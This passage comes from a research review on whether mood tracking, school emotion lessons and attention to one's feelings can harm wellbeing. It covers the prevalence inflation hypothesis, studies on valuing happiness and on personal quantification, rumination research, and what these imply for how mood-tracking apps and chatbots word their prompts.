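Astill Wright and colleagues also suggest prioritizing people who are currently well, are at risk of relapse and already have good insight into their illness, though they grade the evidence for this as very low. But in their depression review, people who already understood the ups and downs of their mood had the most trouble staying motivated, since they learned little from tracking. The researchers describe all their recommendations as interim. They did not have an independent panel assess the evidence, and the studies came from Western countries.

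### Emotion lessons for whole classes

Only one of the 77 studies in the adverse-event review was of adolescents, so the review's rates may not apply to teenagers. Larger studies of young people exist for a related practice, teaching whole school classes about emotions and how to manage them. The pupils do not keep mood records, but the lessons draw many healthy teenagers' attention to their feelings.

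Harvey, White and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention*, tested one such course, WISE Teens. It adapts dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people several ways of handling strong emotions. The trial included 1,071 pupils with an average age of 13.5, of whom 563 took the course and 508 had their usual classes. *Universal DBT intervention in schools*, a summary on the mental health research website The Mental Elf, reports that the trial took place in four Australian schools. It describes the course as eight weekly sessions of just under an hour, with homework, and the usual classes as health and physical education lessons on subjects such as puberty, nutrition and drugs.

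When the course ended, the pupils who had taken it had more depressive symptoms than the comparison group, by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.35), and more anxiety, by 0.28 (0.14 to 0.41). Most of the differences had faded by the follow-up six months later, but these pupils still reported poorer relationships with their mothers, by 0.16 standard deviations, and with their fathers, by 0.17. Harvey and colleagues advised against offering the course to all young teenagers in its current form.

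The trial was not randomised. Schools allocated whole classes within year groups to fit their timetables, and one group was significantly older than the other. The researchers adjusted for age, but the groups may have differed in other ways. All the results come from pupils' own reports, and the researchers did not record attendance, according to PsyPost's *study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school based mental health programs*. The US government's Prevention Services Clearinghouse rated the study "low", the bottom of its three grades, in *WISE Teens*.

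It is also unclear why the pupils got worse. If the course had made them too attentive to their feelings, one might expect their scores for emotional awareness to rise. The Mental Elf reports that these scores fell slightly, although they may not capture how much time a person spends dwelling on a feeling. About 30% of pupils practised the skills at home regularly, and those who practised more tended to have better outcomes. Perhaps eight sessions were enough to raise difficult subjects but not to teach most pupils what to do about them. Or the link with practice may exist because pupils who already felt better were more willing to practise.

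MYRIAD, a trial of mindfulness lessons in English secondary schools, may be a case of harm hidden by an average. *Avoiding erroneous decisions* (Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lessons showed no harm overall on the main outcomes. But among pupils who started with a higher risk of mental health problems, those who had the lessons did slightly worse on depression and wellbeing than those who did not. This result came from an exploratory analysis, and only nine of the trial's 104 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. The finding is a reason to look for the same pattern in other trials, including trials of mood tracking, but it is too weak to show that vulnerable pupils were harmed.

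### The prevalence inflation hypothesis

The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews first published the prevalence inflation hypothesis in 2023 to explain how attention to mental health could increase reported problems. Andrews and Foulkes (2026), in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, restate its two routes. Awareness efforts may lead people to report symptoms they had kept quiet about or failed to recognise (improved recognition). They may also lead people to see milder distress as a symptom of a mental health problem (overinterpretation).

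Improved recognition raises the number of reported problems without making anyone worse, and it may get some people help, but overinterpretation can do harm. A teenager who decides that ordinary nerves are an anxiety disorder may start to avoid parties and presentations, which can make the anxiety worse. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for good and bad effects of awareness campaigns. According to The Mental Elf's summary, *Mental health awareness*, the paper argues that campaigns make people monitor their emotions more, and that people may then mistake normal variation in mood for a sign of illness. The summary also cautions that many of the studies reviewed were small or of low quality.

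Bonell and colleagues find the prevalence inflation hypothesis plausible for programmes that aim to raise awareness, but consider the evidence weak. They object to using trials of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy lessons to support it, because those lessons do not aim to raise awareness of mental illness. The hypothesis also concerns people without an existing problem, whereas much of the evidence of harm comes from pupils whose mental health was already worse. Andrews and Foulkes reply that they never offered those trials as proof of prevalence inflation, and that their doubts about school programmes based on therapy are a separate argument.

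The two sides also disagree about how often school programmes have negative effects. A review that Foulkes and Andrews worked on found at least one negative effect in 8.93% of programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. Bonell and colleagues think chance could explain this. Andrews and Foulkes reply that the share was 33.3% among high-quality studies, and that another review found potential harm in 29% of studies.

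Neither set of percentages is conclusive, because trials measure many outcomes. If a programme has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual threshold, the chance of at least one significant result in the harmful direction is about 22%. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers that chance, but testing more outcomes can raise it. Counting the studies with any negative result is therefore a poor way to measure harm.

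Researchers also disagree about the value of small average benefits. Bonell and colleagues argue that a small improvement across a whole population can prevent more illness than a large improvement in the few who get targeted help. In their view, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would meaningfully reduce the share of young people at the highest risk. Andrews and Foulkes put the long-term effect of universal programmes lower, at 0.07 for depression and 0.09 for anxiety, with intervals that include zero. Their more serious objection is that the effect may depend on a pupil's initial risk. If healthy pupils gain a little and vulnerable pupils lose a lot, the average can improve while the number with serious problems rises.

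The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a trial of two mental health awareness programmes, which Deighton, Thompson and colleagues (2025) reported for the British government in *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions*. The trial involved 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 153 English secondary schools, according to The Mental Elf's *AWARE and INSPIRE*. Youth Aware of Mental Health, which aimed to improve pupils' understanding of mental health, increased their risk of emotional difficulties a year later. The Mental Health and High School Curriculum Guide, which explained common mental disorders, also increased the risk of emotional difficulties and lowered life satisfaction. *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, which Deighton wrote with other critics, accepts that these results lend the hypothesis some support.

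The results fit the hypothesis better than those of WISE Teens do, because the programmes were about awareness and the harm appeared among pupils in general. Better recognition could explain some of the reported difficulties, but it explains the fall in life satisfaction less well, because that question is not about symptoms.

*Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* tested a related idea, that adults report more mental disorder because it carries less stigma than it used to. The study compared trends across English regions from 2009 to 2019 and found no support for this. That is some evidence against greater openness as the reason for rising rates, but the study did not test awareness lessons or overinterpretation.

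The hypothesis suggests that, in mood tracking, the label a person puts on a feeling may matter as much as how often they record it. A teenager who logs "nervous before the exam" has described an ordinary reaction. If a companion replies that this is a symptom of anxiety, it may encourage the teenager to see a disorder where there is none. No trial has tested whether such replies make young users worse.

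## Wanting to be happy and judging how happy one is

The second premise of the argument for harm was that, in some people, attention to mood turns into self-judgement or rumination. People can judge a feeling by labelling it as, say, "anxiety", or by comparing it with how they think they ought to feel. Psychologists have studied self-judgement mainly by looking at what happens to people who badly want to be happy.

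Some researchers claim that wanting to be happy can make people less happy. A student who wants top grades and gets a lower one feels disappointed, but the disappointment does not change the grade and may lead to more studying. When the goal is happiness, disappointment moves the person further from it, because disappointment is itself an unhappy feeling. Suppose someone at their own birthday party feels 7 out of 10 and thinks they should feel 9. If noticing this disappoints them enough to lower their mood to 6, the gap grows from 2 points to 3.

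The paradox occurs only when people hold a high standard for their happiness and repeatedly check whether they meet it. It should also be strongest when life is going well, because people who are disappointed by how they feel at a party, for example, can't blame bad news. A mood tracker makes people check more often, and some trackers may also set the standard.

### Monitoring happiness during a piece of music

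Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein (2003), in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating*, separately tested the effects of trying to be happy and of monitoring one's happiness. Participants listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, chosen because its discords make it hard to tell whether one is enjoying it. One group only listened, a second tried to feel as happy as possible, a third continually moved a slider to show how happy they were, and a fourth did both. Before and after the music, everyone rated their happiness and mood and adjusted a drawn face between a frown and a smile.

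Monitoring reduced happiness on both the numerical scale and the face measure, while trying to be happy mainly lowered mood ratings. Schooler and colleagues suggest that monitoring could reduce happiness by distracting listeners from the music, by making them miss its subtler pleasures, or by inviting them to compare how they felt with how they might have felt, which is the only one of the three that involves self-judgement.

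The evidence is weak. A draft of the chapter, *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, gives neither the number of listeners nor the test statistics for this experiment, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They also suggest that people who had not monitored their happiness may have reasoned, when asked, that they must be happier because they had just heard music. In that case, monitoring made reports more accurate without making people less happy. Constantly moving a slider is also far more intrusive than keeping a mood log that takes a few seconds a day.

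The chapter's second study is weaker support than it looks. In the last week of 1999, 475 people said how much they expected to enjoy New Year's Eve, and afterwards said how much they had enjoyed it. 83% of them enjoyed the night less than they had expected. The shortfall was 2.43 points on a ten-point scale for people who had planned a big party, compared with 0.9 points for those who had planned no celebration.

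But people with high expectations have further to fall. In the researchers' regression, each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, where disappointment was the gap between expected and actual enjoyment. Actual enjoyment therefore still rose slightly:

1 − 0.82 = 0.18 points

People who looked forward to the night more seem to have enjoyed it a little more. But among people with equal expectations, those who planned to spend more time preparing enjoyed the night less, which fits the paradox.

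### An article in praise of happiness

*Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?* (Mauss, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) reported two studies of the high standard people can set for their own happiness. The first measured how much 59 women in the Denver area valued happiness, using seven statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". All the women had been through a stressful event in the previous six months, but the total stress in their lives varied widely.

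Among women with less stress, those who valued happiness more were worse off on all four measures of wellbeing. Valuing happiness one standard deviation more was associated with life satisfaction 0.60 standard deviations lower and depressive symptoms 0.59 standard deviations higher. Among women with more stress, the associations were close to zero. This matches the prediction that the paradox appears when people have good reason to be happy. However, 59 people is a small sample for comparing associations at two levels of stress. One of the seven statements, "I would like to be happier than I generally am", also comes close to measuring unhappiness.

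The second study was an experiment with 69 women, whose average age was 21. Some read a fake newspaper article claiming that people who make themselves happier from moment to moment do better in their relationships, work and health. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a short film clip of either a figure skater winning a gold medal or a man coming home to an empty house after his wife's sudden death.

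The article about happiness had no detectable effect on women who saw the sad clip. Among those who saw the skater, it lowered the ratio of pleasant to unpleasant feelings by about 0.8 standard deviations. The women who read it before seeing the skater also liked a pair of abstract shapes less, which psychologists treat as an indirect sign of lower mood. They scored 3.06 for disappointment on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.71 in the other group, and this difference statistically accounted for the article's effect on their reported feelings.

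Only 35 women saw the happy clip, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5 standard deviations. The questions about disappointment covered whether the women had felt disappointed during the clip and whether they should have enjoyed it more. A woman who just found figure skating dull could have said she felt disappointed without judging her own feelings.

The two experiments suggest different causes for the drop in happiness. In the music study, monitoring happiness was enough to lower it. Mauss and colleagues argue that being aware of happiness and trying to increase it are not harmful in themselves. In their experiment, the article led women to try harder to feel good whichever clip they saw, yet only those who saw the happy clip ended up feeling worse. They therefore attribute the harm to people's negative evaluation of their progress. If awareness alone lowers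 happiness, every check-in does some harm, but if evaluation is responsible, a check-in that prompts no evaluation could be harmless.

### Aspiring to happiness and being concerned about it

Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, argue that the seven statements mix two traits. One is aspiring to happiness, which means treating it as a very important goal. The other is concern about happiness, which means worrying about and judging how happy one is. A typical statement of concern is "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me."

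In their model, a person sets a goal, compares their present state with it, and may react to the result with a meta-emotion, which is a feeling about a feeling. For example, two people may notice that they are enjoying a concert less than they had hoped, and one may think no more about it while the other is disappointed in themselves. Concern makes this disappointment more likely.

Zerwas and colleagues dropped the statement about wanting to be happier and added two about concern. Across five samples with 1,815 people, aspiring and concern emerged as separate but related traits. The 772 people in three of those samples completed the revised questionnaire and measures of wellbeing. The researchers combined life satisfaction, psychological wellbeing and freedom from depressive symptoms into one score, which correlated with the two traits as follows.

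| Sample | Participants | Concern | Aspiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in Denver | 312 | −0.58 | −0.20 |
| Women in the Berkeley area | 159 | −0.43 | 0.01 |
| Online workers in the US and Canada | 301 | −0.28 | 0.05 |
| Pooled estimate | 772 | −0.44 | −0.05 |

A correlation of −0.44 means that differences in concern account for about 19% of the variation in wellbeing, which is a lot for a trait measured with four statements. In the two samples that the researchers questioned again six months later, concern predicted lower wellbeing about equally well. Many people who aspire to happiness also worry about it; the two traits correlated at about 0.55. Among people with equal levels of concern, those who aspired more had better wellbeing.

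To look for meta-emotions, the researchers asked the Berkeley women to name the best event of each day for eight days and to say, for example, whether they felt disappointed about their feelings during it. Women with more concern reported more of these negative meta-emotions, which predicted lower wellbeing six months after the start. This held when the researchers accounted for general worry and how intense the good events were.

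These results do not show that concern makes people unhappy. Zerwas and colleagues did not test whether concern predicted a change in wellbeing, so a woman who was depressed throughout could have scored high on concern at the start and low on wellbeing at the end. Of 20 associations between concern and wellbeing, 16 remained significant after they controlled for a general tendency to worry, but in two of the three samples they measured that tendency with a single statement, "I worry a lot". They call for experiments that change people's level of concern.

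A survey of 510 Americans in *The pressure to avoid negative emotions might help explain why some approaches* (Dolan, 2021) points to a similar mechanism. People who valued happiness highly tended to pressure themselves not to feel depressed or anxious, which partly explained their greater depressive symptoms and lower life satisfaction. People who arranged their days to include things they enjoyed had better wellbeing. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the link may run the other way, with people who often feel bad minding it more.

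### Larger samples and other cultures

The largest study had more favourable results. *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?* followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023. Those who generally valued happiness more had higher life satisfaction, more pleasant feelings and fewer unpleasant ones.

The study also compared each person with themselves over time, which rules out stable differences between people, such as upbringing, as an explanation. When people valued happiness more than they usually did, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, but their pleasant and unpleasant feelings had both increased. A separate analysis found that people had better wellbeing when they valued happiness more. The paradox predicts the rise in unpleasant feelings but not the rise in pleasant ones. Surveys a year apart would also miss disappointment that lasts for an evening. Because the results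 are for valuing happiness as a whole, they don't show whether an increase in concern would have done harm.

Culture may matter too. *How to be happy from East to West* (Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an earlier comparison by Ford and colleagues, valuing happiness predicted lower wellbeing in the United States, had no association with it in Germany, and predicted higher wellbeing in Russia and East Asia. Ford and colleagues attributed the difference to what people mean by happiness. If it means time with friends or helping others, a person can pursue it without inspecting their own feelings.

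Zhang and colleagues surveyed 721 people in mainland China and 349 in Britain, the United States and Canada. In China, people who valued happiness more also defined it in more social terms, and people who defined it that way had higher wellbeing. The Chinese participants listed more things they did to become happy than the Western participants did, and more feasible ones. They did not list more social activities, though, so having practical options may matter as much as defining happiness socially. In a second round of surveys during pandemic lockdowns, valuing happiness was associated with higher wellbeing in both the Chinese and the Western samples, which suggests that the association does not depend on culture alone. Surveys like these cannot show whether valuing happiness improved anyone's wellbeing.

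Given these findings, it is hard to argue that wanting to be happy is bad for people in general. The narrower claim about concern fits the evidence better, but the five samples supporting it came from the United States and Canada.

Later surveys have repeatedly found the negative association in Western samples, including in studies of depressive symptoms. The experimental finding has less support. Zerwas and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both reviewed the earlier evidence in 2024, and they cited the original film experiment but no replication. Dolan mentions a 2018 experiment in which valuing happiness increased rumination after a failure. This gives some support to the idea that valuing happiness can backfire, but the effect appeared in a bad situation, where the film experiment found none. The causal evidence that a high standard for happiness spoils a good moment therefore still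 comes largely from the film experiment, in which 35 women watched the skater.

### Counting an enjoyable activity

Measurement might also spoil people's enjoyment whether or not they want to be happy. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, Etkin (2016) had people colour, walk or read, and let some of them see a running count of their shapes, steps or pages. The participants then rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

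| Activity | Participants | Enjoyment with count | Enjoyment without count | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 105 | 4.63 | 5.13 | 0.062 |
| Walking for a day | 91 | 4.82 | 5.33 | 0.030 |
| Walking for a day, second experiment | 100 | 4.47 | 5.21 | 0.001 |
| Reading | 310, in six groups | 5.19 | 5.97 | 0.003 |
| Reading, online participants | 236 | 5.27 | 5.64 | 0.057 |
| Reading, count optional | 66 | 4.68 | 5.37 | 0.020 |

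Two of the six results narrowly miss the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but all six are in the same direction. The count usually made people do more. Those who saw a shape counter coloured about nine shapes in ten minutes instead of seven, though independent judges rated their drawings as less creative.

Etkin's explanation is that people usually keep count when they work, not when they play, so a counter makes a pleasant activity feel like work. People who could see their step count did rate walking as more like work. In a follow-up to the colouring experiment, the comparison group saw a random letter that changed after each shape. The number still reduced enjoyment more than the letter did, so the interruption alone does not explain the effect.

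In the second walking experiment, counting also affected wellbeing. At the end of the day, people Etkin had asked to look at their step count rated their happiness and satisfaction at 4.59 on average, compared with 5.18 for people with sealed pedometers. A third group could look if they wanted to, and 71% did. The group's average was 4.62, but its difference from the sealed-pedometer group was less certain (P = 0.073).

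The effect may also continue after the count disappears. In the online reading experiment, people who had seen a page count read less once it was gone. In the last experiment, 27.3% of those who could see the count chose to go on reading, compared with 48.5% of those who could not. Etkin reports this difference as significant, but with 33 people in each group, those percentages give a P value of about 0.08.

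Counting did less harm when the activity had a purpose. When Etkin introduced reading as useful and educational, the page count no longer reduced enjoyment. In another test with 300 people, those whose goal was to read as many pages as possible seemed to enjoy reading slightly more with the count than without it.

These counters showed how much people had done, not how they felt. The results therefore apply most directly to a companion that counts walks or minutes of meditation. They extend to mood scores only if rating an evening with friends makes it feel like a task. That could happen to a healthy person who tracks their mood out of curiosity. It seems less likely for someone with bipolar disorder who records their mood to detect the next episode, because their tracking already has a purpose.

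Research on self-tracking in general is more encouraging. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Self‐quantification and consumer well‐being*, combined 88 studies with 42,102 people and found that tracking had a positive effect on wellbeing overall. Tracking also reduced wellbeing through its effects on body image and self-esteem, which fits the idea that measurement does harm when it leads people to judge themselves. The overall benefit was smaller in individualistic cultures. Much of this tracking concerns fitness, weight and sleep, but Jain and colleagues also list a 2024 study by Boghrati and colleagues in which tracking emotions made positive ones last longer, the opposite of what the music experiment would suggest.

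### Which features of a tracker could induce concern

None of these experiments compared mood trackers with and without scores, streaks or targets, so the likely effects of these features have to be inferred from the research on standards and judgement.

A percentage score like Earkick's lets people compare their mood with a maximum, which a word such as "pleasant" doesn't have. People who log words can still compare this week with last on a chart of past entries.

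A target makes the standard explicit. This is probably riskier for mood than for steps or reading, because being upset about missing a mood target lowers mood further. The readers in Etkin's study may have enjoyed having a target, but missing a page target doesn't undo the reading already done.

The effect of a streak should depend on what it counts. A streak of days with an entry sets a standard for record-keeping, so breaking it implies nothing about how happy the user is, though trying to keep it going may make the entries feel like a chore. A streak of good days would be worse, because one sad evening would end it, giving users a reason to record "fine" when they felt sad.

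A chatbot that tells a user "You've had a bad week" makes a judgement the user may not have made. The film experiment suggests that such comments could do the most harm when life is going well. A user whose week included a funeral can easily explain a low average mood, but a chatbot that reports a dip during a holiday is telling the user they were unhappy when they had every reason to enjoy themselves.

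Asking users to explain their feelings carries a different risk. Schooler and colleagues review experiments in which people analysed their reasons for liking something. Jam tasters who did this gave ratings that had little to do with experts' ratings, while other tasters came fairly close to the experts. People who analysed why they liked certain art posters were less satisfied two weeks later with the one they had taken home. In another study, people analysed why they rated their relationship with a partner as they did. When they then had only three seconds to rate it, their answers predicted their later ratings as well as those of people who had not analysed their reasons. These studies were about preferences and relationships, not mood, but they suggest that a quick tap on a scale may capture a feeling better than an answer to "Why do you think you feel that way?"

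Other tracking features need not encourage concern about happiness. A tracker can store an entry without averaging it, or show which activities went with better days so the user can plan more of them. Such planning resembles the habit associated with better wellbeing in the American survey. Mauss and colleagues suggest that therapies based on accepting unpleasant feelings may work partly by making people value happiness less. A companion could encourage the same attitude by replying that a flat day is ordinary and needs no fixing. Replying "Let's get that mood back up!" could add to the pressure to feel happy.

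Users' preferences are a poor guide to which features are harmless. When Etkin offered 104 people a count of their steps, 88% wanted it, and on average the group expected it to make walking more enjoyable. But in both of Etkin's walking experiments, people who could see their step count enjoyed walking less.

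## When attention to feelings becomes rumination

People who worry about whether they are happy enough seem to be most at risk on good days, when they can't blame their circumstances for feeling flat. Attention to mood can also turn into rumination, mainly on bad days, because people ruminate in response to low mood. A check-in could therefore set off rumination just after a user has reported feeling terrible.

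Rumination is easy to confuse with more useful kinds of thinking. Suppose someone spends an evening thinking about a poor review at work. If they keep going over how bad they feel and what this means, they are ruminating. If they imagine losing their job next year, they are worrying. *Does Repetitive Negative Thinking Influence Alcohol Use?* describes rumination as concerned with past losses and worry with future threats, but treats the two as similar because both are hard to control and worsen mood. If the person works out what went wrong, lists possible remedies and picks one to try, they are solving a problem. If they are simply curious about why criticism bothers them, they are reflecting.

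*Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008) reviewed research on what happens when people go over the same thing repeatedly. Doing so made some people more vulnerable to depression and anxiety, but it also helped people to plan and to recover from upsetting events. A tracker that records only mood cannot show whether a user's repetitive thinking was the harmful or the helpful kind.

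### Rumination in low and ordinary moods

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed response styles theory in the late 1980s to explain how rumination contributes to depression. According to the theory, people respond to sadness in habitual ways. Some focus on the sadness, its causes and its consequences, which deepens or prolongs it. Others do something pleasant and absorbing, and their mood lifts sooner. People who ruminate often think it is useful. *The Consequences of Dysphoric Rumination* (Lyubomirsky and Tkach, 2003) cites two decades of research against the common belief that looking inward when depressed will bring insight and solutions.

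Researchers have tested the theory by getting people to ruminate. Typically, some participants spend about eight minutes thinking about their feelings and what these might mean, while others picture things unrelated to themselves. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998), in *Effects of Ruminative and Distracting Responses to Depressed Mood*, compared these tasks in students with and without a low mood. Low-mood students who ruminated recalled more negatively biased memories of their own lives than either low-mood students who distracted themselves or students in an ordinary mood.

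Rumination can also lower mood directly. *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms* cites an experiment in which ruminating worsened the mood of depressed participants and distraction improved it. Later researchers found the same in people without a disorder after first putting them in a bad mood.

Lyubomirsky, Kasri and Zehm (2003) describe the process as amplification. A low mood already makes people's thinking more negative, and focusing on themselves strengthens this effect, while distraction interferes with it. Someone who asks themselves why they are sad may remember their parents' separation and conclude that they always fail, which gives them more to be sad about. If this is right, a question about feelings should do little harm on an ordinary day but more after a low mood score, when a caring chatbot is most likely to ask one.

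However, these experiments show the effects of rumination after it has started. They don't show that a question about mood starts it. Participants were also told to ruminate for eight minutes, much longer than the few seconds it takes to choose a number.

*Rethinking Rumination* (Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky, 2008) found good support for the theory's claims that rumination worsens depression, impairs problem-solving and erodes support from other people. But rumination predicted who would become depressed more consistently than how long their depression would last.

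Moberly and Watkins (2008), in *Ruminative self-focus, negative life events, and negative affect*, looked for the same process in daily life. A watch prompted people eight times a day for a week to rate their mood and how much they were focusing on their feelings and problems. When the 106 people whose data they analysed reported more of this focus at one prompt, their mood tended to be worse at the next. This focus accounted for about a quarter of the link between an unpleasant event and worse mood at the following prompt.

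The researchers did not adjust for mood at the earlier prompt, though. People who already felt bad may have focused more on their problems and then still felt bad an hour or two later. The researchers also did not test whether the prompts themselves caused rumination. Of the 139 people who agreed to take part, one withdrew because recording their mood was upsetting.

### Brooding and reflective pondering

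The standard questionnaire on rumination can exaggerate the link between rumination and depression. It asks how often people do 22 things when they feel down, including "think about how sad you feel". Depressed people are likely to say they often do this because they are sad, whether or not they tend to ruminate.

In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) removed 12 statements that overlapped with symptoms of depression. They then analysed the answers of 1,130 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area who were interviewed twice, a year apart. The ten remaining statements fell into two groups of five, which they named brooding and reflection (or reflective pondering).

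| | Brooding | Reflective pondering |
|---|---|---|
| Typical statement | "Why can't I handle things better?" | "Write down what you are thinking and analyze it" |
| Correlation with depression at the first interview | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Correlation with depression a year later | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Correlation a year later, with depression at the first interview held constant | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The last row is a calculation from the published correlations. Depression at the first interview correlated at 0.60 with depression at the second, so for brooding the calculation is:

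(0.37 − 0.60 × 0.44) ÷ √[(1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.44²)] ≈ 0.15

People who brooded were somewhat more depressed a year later than their starting level of depression would predict, while reflective pondering made almost no difference to the prediction. But something else, such as a bad marriage, could have caused both the brooding and the later depression.

People who reflect more also tend to brood more, with a correlation of 0.37, so an app that invites users to reflect may lead some of them to brood. Several of the statements used to measure brooding involve comparison with a standard, such as wishing a situation had gone better or asking why other people don't have the same problems. Brooding may therefore overlap with concern about happiness.

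### "Why" questions and "how" questions

The word "why" is not harmful in itself. It appears in three of the five brooding statements and in three of the reflective ones, such as analysing recent events to understand why one is depressed. The brooding versions are closer to complaints than to questions. For example, someone who asks "Why do I always react this way?" already assumes that they always do.

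Watkins proposed that the harm depends partly on how abstract the thinking is. Abstract thinking is about the causes, meaning and implications of an event, while concrete thinking is about details such as what happened, in what order, and what to do next. *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences* associates abstract thinking with "why" questions and concrete thinking with "how" questions. For example, someone who concludes "I'm bad at relationships" has a reason to expect trouble in every relationship and nothing specific to change, while someone who notices that they interrupted a friend twice at dinner can apologise.

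According to *Concrete vs. Abstract Processing in Repetitive Negative Thinking*, Watkins holds that the harm depends on how people think rather than on negative thoughts as such. A check-in about a bad evening could then be harmless if it kept to what happened that evening. But Watkins's review also found that the content of the thoughts and the person's state and situation mattered, so concrete wording may not protect everyone.

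Suppose a user has a tense dinner with their sister and records their mood as 3 out of 10. Their chatbot asks, "Why do you feel this way?" Earlier quarrels come to mind easily in a low mood, so the user may answer, "I ruin every relationship." If the chatbot then asks why they think so, the conversation moves further from the dinner and toward a general judgment of the user's character.

The other user's chatbot asks, "What happened just before, and what would help tonight?" This user may remember a remark about money and decide to message their sister, or to go to bed and call her in the morning. The question directs them to one event and then to an action, after which they have less reason to keep talking about their mood.

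The difference will not always be this clear. The first user might answer the abstract question concretely, by saying that they slept for four hours. The second question assumes that something happened and that something would help, so it could frustrate someone who is grieving or whose mood has no obvious cause. The example also applies research on people's own thoughts to a question from software, so the benefit of the second wording is a prediction that a trial would have to test.

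### When putting feelings into words helps

Naming a feeling, which psychologists call affect labelling, can weaken it, so attention to feelings does not always lead to rumination. In laboratory studies, people who chose a word for the emotion in an upsetting picture tended to react less strongly than people who only looked at the picture. Affect labelling may be one reason why young people who rated a negative mood twice rated it lower the second time.

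Affect labelling is brief. Someone who taps "disappointed" in a mood log has named the feeling and can put the phone away. The benefit of naming a feeling may not carry over to a long conversation about where the disappointment came from.

In expressive writing, people write about an upsetting experience, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on each of several days. It helps some people, though the average benefit is small. Watkins cites its originator, James Pennebaker, among the researchers who think that people need to go over upsetting events to come to terms with them. Expressive writing may differ from rumination because the writer has to put events in order and stops when the session ends. The findings on reflective pondering also suggest that writing down and analysing one's thoughts need not be risky, since doing so is one of the five statements used to measure it.

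Watkins reviewed studies of people who deliberately take time to work out what they are feeling. Some linked this habit to better adjustment and others to more distress.

Distraction can lift someone's mood for an evening, but it doesn't resolve a problem such as an overdue bill. Brief, controllable worry can be useful because it can draw attention to an urgent problem, remind people of an unresolved one and motivate them to prepare. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever a user mentioned something sad might prevent some rumination, but it would also leave people alone with problems they needed to discuss.

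### App trials that measured rumination

In the trials below, which tested apps that prompt people several times a day, average rumination mostly fell or stayed about the same. If mood tracking commonly caused rumination, these apps should have increased it. However, none of the trials compared tracking alone with no tracking.

In *Brief App-Based Mood Monitoring and Mindfulness Intervention for First-Year College Students*, Hilt, Vachhani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 88 students to one of two versions of an app. Both versions prompted them three times a day for three weeks to rate how sad, anxious, happy and calm they felt. The app also asked how much they had been focusing on their emotions and on their problems. One version added short mindfulness exercises, which train people to notice thoughts and feelings without judging them.

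Rumination fell in both groups, as did depression, anxiety and urges to self-injure. The improvements lasted throughout the 12-week follow-up, and most were medium to large. Worry did not change in either group.

Hilt and colleagues conclude that mood monitoring is effective with or without mindfulness, but their trial had no group that went without the app. Rumination may have fallen because first-year students felt better as they settled in. People may also report fewer problems when they complete a questionnaire a second time, although that alone would probably have lowered worry scores too. The result is still some evidence against harm. If the prompts had made typical students ruminate much more, something else must have reduced their rumination by even more.

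The questions about focusing on emotions and problems make the result even harder to interpret. A student who rates how much they were dwelling on their problems may notice the habit and stop. An app that asked only about mood might not have that effect.

Rumination is also difficult to measure. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures of it in 320 users of the app, including these students. A questionnaire asked what people usually did when they felt sad or stressed, while the app asked what they had been doing just before the prompt. Changes on the two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

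One reason is that the changes in the app ratings were not very reliable. People may also revise their view of their habits without changing what they do from hour to hour, or the reverse. Improvement on either measure predicted improvement in depression, so both seem to measure something real. A trial that used only one could miss a change in rumination that the other would have detected.

Another trial tested the same app on people at greater risk. Hilt, Swords and Webb (2023), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of a Mindfulness Mobile Application for Ruminative Adolescents*, recruited 152 adolescents aged 12 to 15 who said they ruminated at least sometimes. After three weeks, those who got the mindfulness exercises had improved more in rumination, depression and anxiety than those who only tracked their mood. The advantage in rumination lasted six weeks, but the groups mostly did not differ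 after that.

The adolescents in the mindfulness group also became less judgemental about their thoughts and feelings, and this change statistically accounted for their greater fall in rumination. They rated their mood more often than the other group because the app prompted them again after each exercise. The extra ratings did not prevent a better outcome in this trial, where these adolescents also learned what to do with the feelings they noticed.

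*Self-directed digital interventions for the improvement of emotion regulation* (Thomson, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) found that rumination worsened to a clinically significant degree in a quarter of the adolescents who used a mindfulness app, although the group improved on average. Some of those who got worse might have done so without the app.

Thomson and colleagues also report four adverse events, two in each group, all involving greater awareness of negative thoughts and feelings. The reviewers suggest that mood monitoring can sometimes harm people who have no adequate way of dealing with the emotions they identify. Four cases are too few to test this, but they match what some psychiatric patients said in interviews about being confronted with their low moods.

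Edge (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of a Self-Help Mobile Phone App*, tested MyMoodCoach with 236 people in Britain aged 16 to 24 who had high levels of worry or rumination. Half could use the app for six weeks, while the others waited for access as a comparison group. The app prompted users five times a day to rate their mood and rumination, and they could see their answers on a graph. It also taught them to spot the warning signs of rumination and respond differently, for instance by becoming more active or thinking in concrete terms.

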